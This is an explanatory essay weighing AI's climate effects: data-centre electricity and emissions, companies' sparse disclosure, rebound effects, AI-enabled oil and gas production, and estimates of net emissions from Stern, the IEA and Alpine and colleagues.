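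*Unmasking the Fear of AI's Energy Demand*, by Ramachandran, Lloyd and Wang, criticises Luccioni by name. The three write for the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research centre that favours abundant energy. They say she wants governments to restrict AI's energy use through "sobriety" measures or a carbon tax, which they see as one more way to resist a high-energy world. They point out that electric cars in the United States may use about as much electricity as data centres by 2030, and that few people object to the cars. They also suspect that forecasts count some data centres twice, because developers approach several utilities before choosing a site.

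Double counting is a valid concern about projections, but it doesn't account for electricity that companies have already used. The comparison with electric cars is weaker, because an electric car usually replaces one that burns petrol, whereas most AI computing is new demand. Luccioni uses "sobriety" to mean a choice that users make, though she told AFP that legislation could start once companies had become more transparent. Ramachandran and colleagues expected utilities and technology companies to meet the demand with a mix that included nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power. Companies have signed such deals, but the Chevron contract shows that they are also buying gas.

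### The energy of a single prompt

Google reported in August 2025 that a median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and caused an estimated 0.03 grams of emissions. The energy figure is a serious measurement because it includes idle machines and cooling, which many earlier estimates left out. The emissions figure is market-based. At the average emissions rate implied by Alphabet's location-based total, the electricity alone would cause about 0.08 grams, still a very small amount.

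Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt gives people no reason to worry about a single short question, but it shows very little about the energy use of AI as a whole. If people sent Gemini a billion such prompts a day, an invented number, the prompts would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the 42 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025. Most of that electricity must go elsewhere, whether to video, search, cloud customers, training new models or prompts that need far more energy than the median. Google's figure excludes training, images and video.

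### What the companies do not publish

Luccioni's main answer to these objections is that companies do not publish the totals needed to settle them. *Misinformation by Omission*, which she wrote with Gamazaychikov, Theo Alves da Costa and Emma Strubell, makes her most detailed case for this. They used a dataset from the research group Epoch AI to examine 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025, and sorted them by whether the developer had published energy use or emissions, had released enough information for outsiders to estimate them, or had done neither.

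Direct environmental disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers of 10% of that year's notable models published some figure. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had no disclosure. The researchers also looked at use in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with no environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of use, measured in tokens, and a model whose developer had published figures directly accounted for only 2%. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, but ordinary ChatGPT users had no better information.

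The researchers traced one weak estimate that spread in the absence of better data, the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. It began with a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI. De Vries-Gao combined the remark with the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had published in 2009, and arrived at about 3 watt-hours per request. The researchers checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison. Google's later median for Gemini is less than a tenth of the 3 watt-hour estimate, although it describes a different company's product two years later.

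The claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes has a similar history. It comes from a 2019 paper by Strubell and others, who estimated 284 tonnes for an unusual procedure that automatically searches for a better model design. The same paper gave about 12 kilograms for training one ordinary model. Journalists applied the larger figure to AI training in general, which was wrong at the time. That figure is now too low for the biggest models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about forty times as much. So missing data can make AI look better or worse than it is.

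Disclosure has improved only in places. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they publish, found that ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Microsoft's 2026 report gives data-centre electricity and water use by metropolitan area for the first time, which helps people who live nearby. However, it does not separate AI from other computing in those data centres.

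The lack of data limits Luccioni's case as well as her opponents'. The published accounts show that Google and Microsoft are using far more electricity and that their emissions have risen, in Microsoft's case by either accounting method. They do not show how much of those emissions comes from AI, let alone from chatbots.

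## Whether AI's savings can outweigh its growth

Gates predicted that AI would save more than data centres add. Whether he is right depends on four quantities:

net effect = direct emissions + rebound + enabled emissions − avoided emissions

Direct emissions come from making, powering and cooling the hardware that runs AI. Rebound emissions come from extra consumption when AI makes something cheaper or easier. Enabled emissions come from activities that AI makes possible, such as burning oil that would otherwise have stayed underground. Avoided emissions are those that would have occurred without AI. If avoided emissions exceed the other three combined, AI is helping the climate. Gates compared only direct emissions with avoided emissions.

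### What Gates's 6% could mean

AI and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 but caused about 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). The second share is smaller because most of those emissions come from fuel burned outside power stations, in vehicles, boilers and factories. Gates's 6% could therefore represent very different amounts, depending on which total it refers to.

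The table assumes that the world uses about 30,000 TWh of electricity and 120,000 TWh of total energy a year, and that each megawatt-hour of electricity causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts emissions from burning fuel at 35 billion tonnes in 2024.

| If data centres accounted for 6% of the world's... | Electricity used (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Share of fuel emissions |
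|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,800 | 700 | 2% |
| Energy in all forms | 7,200 | 2,900 | 8% |
| Emissions | 5,250 | 2,100 | 6% |

AI would have to cut emissions elsewhere by the amount in the last column to break even on direct emissions. If Gates meant electricity, a 2% cut would be enough, and the cut of more than 6% he expected would leave a large net saving. If he meant all energy, a 6% cut would not be enough.

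The electricity reading is far more plausible, because 7,200 TWh is about seven times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The IEA projects that data centres will cause 1% of fuel emissions by then, or 1.4% in its fast-growth "Lift-Off Case". So a fairly small cut would offset AI's direct emissions, and Gates was right that people can exaggerate this part of the problem.

### The case for a net saving

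Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 in just three sectors. Nicholas Stern, a climate economist at the London School of Economics, and his co-authors object that earlier studies by Microsoft and Google, working with consultancies, were not peer-reviewed and did not fully disclose their methods.

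They assumed that a new product spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. How far it spreads depends on whether it is affordable, attractive and easy to obtain. They scored each of these on a five-step scale, weighted the scores differently in each sector, and matched every combination of scores to a market share. Then they judged how AI would change the scores by 2035 and used the new scores to find the new market share. If AI found proteins that gave meat substitutes a better texture, for example, the attractiveness score would rise and so would predicted sales. For power and transport, they also estimated how much more efficiently people would use the equipment.

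| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wind and solar plants deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes take 18–33% of the market, or 27–50% in the most ambitious scenario, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

Almost the whole gap between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes comes from meat and dairy. The higher figure requires AI to make substitutes as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product within about a decade. The power estimate is also optimistic. Better forecasts can only increase a grid's wind and solar supply by letting it use electricity that would otherwise go to waste. A 20% gain would require the grid to be wasting a sixth of its wind and solar output, and most grids waste much less.

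Stern and colleagues were stricter in estimating AI's emissions. They counted all uses of AI, gave companies no credit for clean-power contracts, and estimated that data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Even with the highest of those figures and the lowest estimate of savings, AI would avoid twice what it emitted. But they left out rebound effects and AI's use in high-emission activities, which are two of the four quantities needed to calculate its net effect.

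The IEA reached a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. It estimated that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. For instance, better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy. The estimated cut, which excludes any breakthroughs AI might bring, is four times the data-centre emissions the agency projects for 2035, or three times those in its Lift-Off Case. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, concluded that fears that AI would greatly worsen climate change were overstated, and so were hopes that AI alone would solve it.

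However, the agency warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Many firms lack the data, the digital equipment or the skilled staff. A year later, the agency found that the energy sector was still not taking full advantage of AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the agency's newer estimate that AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use, but only if deployment scales up.

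The comparison is between forecast emissions and potential savings. Companies are already building the data centres, but the savings depend on people adopting tools that are not yet widely used. A third of the IEA's potential savings would only match data-centre emissions in the Lift-Off Case, while a quarter would match them in the base case.

Systemiq, the consultancy whose staff co-wrote the Stern paper, said in its press release that incentives to use AI to cut emissions may be weak without public policy. Luccioni and colleagues similarly warn in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that uses such as managing power grids may lose out to more profitable ones. Kate Crawford, one of the paper's three authors, works at Microsoft Research.

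### Jevons and the rebound effect

Their paper is mainly about what happens after an efficiency gain. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Needing less coal for the same work made steam power cheaper, so more industries used it, and their extra demand exceeded the coal saved. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

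Luccioni and colleagues describe several ways AI could have a similar effect. One is direct rebound, in which a more efficient product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. They give AI hardware as an example. Nvidia's chips keep getting more efficient, yet the company shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before.

An indirect rebound affects a different product, as when a driver saves money on fuel and spends it on a flight. Luccioni and her coauthors give the AI example of people replacing their phones to get features such as Apple Intelligence, which runs only on recent iPhones. The example fits the definition only loosely, because someone who buys a new phone for its AI is not spending money that AI saved them.

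Economy-wide rebounds occur when a technology changes what many industries produce and use. In the paper's example, which is favourable to the climate, technology companies' purchase agreements help to build wind and solar farms that also supply other customers. The paper also discusses induced consumption, where a technology prompts people to buy more, as targeted advertising does. A 2013 source cited in the paper attributes almost a third of Amazon's sales to its recommendation system.

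A simple case shows the arithmetic of a direct rebound. Total energy use is the energy per query multiplied by the number of queries. Suppose a company halves the energy per query and the number of queries triples:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Total use rises by half. If queries had doubled, the total would have stayed the same, and with anything less it would have fallen.

This is a Jevons paradox only if the efficiency gain led people to send more queries. Suppose the number of queries would have doubled anyway because the model had improved. Without the efficiency gain, energy use would have risen from 100 units to 200. With it, energy use rose to 150, so the gain saved 50 units even though the total went up. To show that efficiency caused the rise, someone has to estimate how many queries people would have sent without the gain.

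The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in energy history, yet data centres' total use rose 17% in 2025. As Luccioni expected, efficiency alone has not held the total down. The figures also don't show how much of the growth came from AI becoming cheaper, rather than from AI becoming better or companies spending heavily to compete with one another.

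Luccioni and colleagues also cite evidence that complicates their argument. Google found from customer data that AI navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%, whereas other researchers have argued that automating household chores and office work increases resource use overall. The navigation result comes from a company report on Salt Lake City, and lower emissions on existing journeys would not rule out people driving more once driving became easier. Still, Google measured a saving, while Luccioni and colleagues make a good case that rebound is plausible but do not measure it or estimate its size.

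Others have tried, with very different results. Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz estimated that AI's effect on productivity would increase US energy use by 0.03% and carbon dioxide emissions by 0.02% annually (Georgia Tech, 2025). The added emissions come to about 900,000 tonnes a year (Giles, 2025, *AI Adoption in the U.S. Adds ~900,000 Tonnes of CO₂ Annually*).

John Sterman, a management professor at MIT, and Jennifer Turliuk used a climate simulator to model what would happen if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger. Expected warming in 2100 rose from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, MIT Sloan reports, while AI's direct emissions added only about 0.1°C. The 25% is an assumption, though it is modest compared with some forecasts. This study and Harding and Moreno-Cruz's differ mainly in how much growth they attribute to AI. Harding and Moreno-Cruz's came out in November 2025, and AI has become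 much more capable since, so its estimate may already be too low.

Luccioni and her co-authors think it is inadequate to ask whether AI is "net positive or net negative" for the climate, because the answer depends on how people use AI and how governments regulate it. She has been blunter in public. In e-mc2.gr's *'Just an unbelievable amount of pollution'*, she complains that people assume that if AI's energy use is a problem, "it will somehow be solved". That complaint is compatible with the paper, but her remark to AFP about accelerating the climate crisis sounds more like a verdict on AI's overall effect, which, according to the paper, nobody has enough information to give. Gates did make a claim about the net effect, however, and nobody can refute it without trying to estimate that effect.

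### Oil, gas and enabled emissions

AI also helps companies extract fossil fuels, which both Gates and Stern's team left out. Luccioni and colleagues discuss an agreement between Microsoft and ExxonMobil, announced in 2019. According to Atkin (2026), in *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought*, the companies said it could help Exxon produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day. Burning that much oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 0.43 tonnes per barrel. That is almost twice the increase in Microsoft's reported emissions in fiscal 2025. Microsoft's accounts did not include emissions from the extra oil.

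The world's emissions would rise by less than that, because some of Exxon's extra oil would replace oil from other producers. Luccioni and her co-authors wrote that enabled emissions were hard to quantify because companies disclose so little. In August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev published the first detailed attempt at a worldwide estimate in npj Climate Action. Luccioni was not involved.

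The researchers used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how producers and consumers respond to changing prices until supply matches demand in every market. They represented AI as a productivity gain, meaning more output from the same labour and equipment. When oil becomes cheaper to extract, its price falls and people burn more of it, while cheaper solar power displaces some fossil fuel. The researchers based the productivity gains on existing data and forecasts, and adjusted the model to match the IEA's projections for 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. The model also covers electricity transmission, shipping and energy-intensive industry (Chandrashekar, 2026, *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing*).

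The researchers ran 64 scenarios with different levels of AI adoption. When AI raised productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where fossil fuels gained nothing from AI (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*).

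The study also found that emissions would break even if renewables gained four to five times as much productivity as fossil fuels. Both findings can hold only if none of the 64 scenarios gave renewables such a large advantage, so the first depends partly on which scenarios the researchers chose. The break-even ratio is more informative because it implies that when renewables and fossil fuels gain equally, renewables offset only about a fifth to a quarter of the extra fossil emissions.

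Fossil fuels benefit more, largely because they still supply far more of the world's energy, so the same percentage gain affects a larger quantity. In *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026), Holly Alpine adds that permits and fragmented regulation hold renewables back, and that AI does little about either. The model does not explicitly include such barriers, so if anything it overestimates how much renewables gain.

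The study also omits breakthroughs such as fusion or long-duration storage, which would favour Altman's argument. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised on the study, told Axios that he did not know how anyone could anticipate and model them. Brian Janous, a data-centre developer who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft, thinks clean technology will win anyway and would rather focus on using AI to help it. The American Petroleum Institute replied that the industry was producing more energy while reducing its emissions. Emissions from producing oil can fall while emissions from burning it rise, and the study is about the total.

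The Alpines have an interest in the result. They resigned from Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which seeks to hold technology companies accountable for such work. But their study was peer reviewed, and Chepeliev is a Purdue University economist who works on the underlying model. The evidence about productivity is a bigger worry, because much of what the public knows about AI's value to oil companies comes from those companies and their consultants, who have reasons to exaggerate it. Joshi found that technology companies similarly exaggerated AI's climate benefits.

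In December 2026 Roberts asked Holly Alpine and Chepeliev whether other suppliers would step in if Microsoft stopped selling AI to oil companies. Other suppliers might, and if they did, Microsoft's withdrawal would change its own responsibility more than it changed global emissions. That would be a reason for rules covering the whole industry, but it would not affect the estimate of AI's overall effect on emissions.

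### Doing the sum

The table combines the estimates, though only roughly. It starts with the 470 million tonnes of direct emissions in 2035 implied by the IEA's Lift-Off Case and subtracts different fractions of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings. The last two columns add the low and high results of the study by Alpine and colleagues. All figures are in millions of tonnes a year, and a minus sign means that AI lowers emissions.

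| Share of potential savings achieved | Direct emissions only | With low fossil-fuel effect | With high fossil-fuel effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −930 | −460 | +870 |
| Half | −230 | +240 | +1,570 |
| A quarter | +120 | +590 | +1,920 |

The studies overlap because the Alpine results already include some savings from renewables and industry, so the last two columns are somewhat too favourable to AI. The table also leaves out any rebound from faster economic growth. Stern and colleagues give larger estimates. If AI achieved even their low figure in full, emissions would rise only if data centres and fossil-fuel effects were both near the top of their ranges. Gates's prediction is therefore possible, but it requires climate tools to be widely adopted and AI to have only a small effect on oil and gas, and he gave no evidence for either.

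An annual balance also doesn't show whether the emissions come before the savings. Suppose AI adds 300 million tonnes of emissions a year for ten years and then saves 600 million tonnes a year. It would take another five years just to cancel the earlier emissions. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this a "carbon debt". Cancelling the emissions later would not undo the damage from the extra warming in the meantime, such as melted ice sheets and burned forests.
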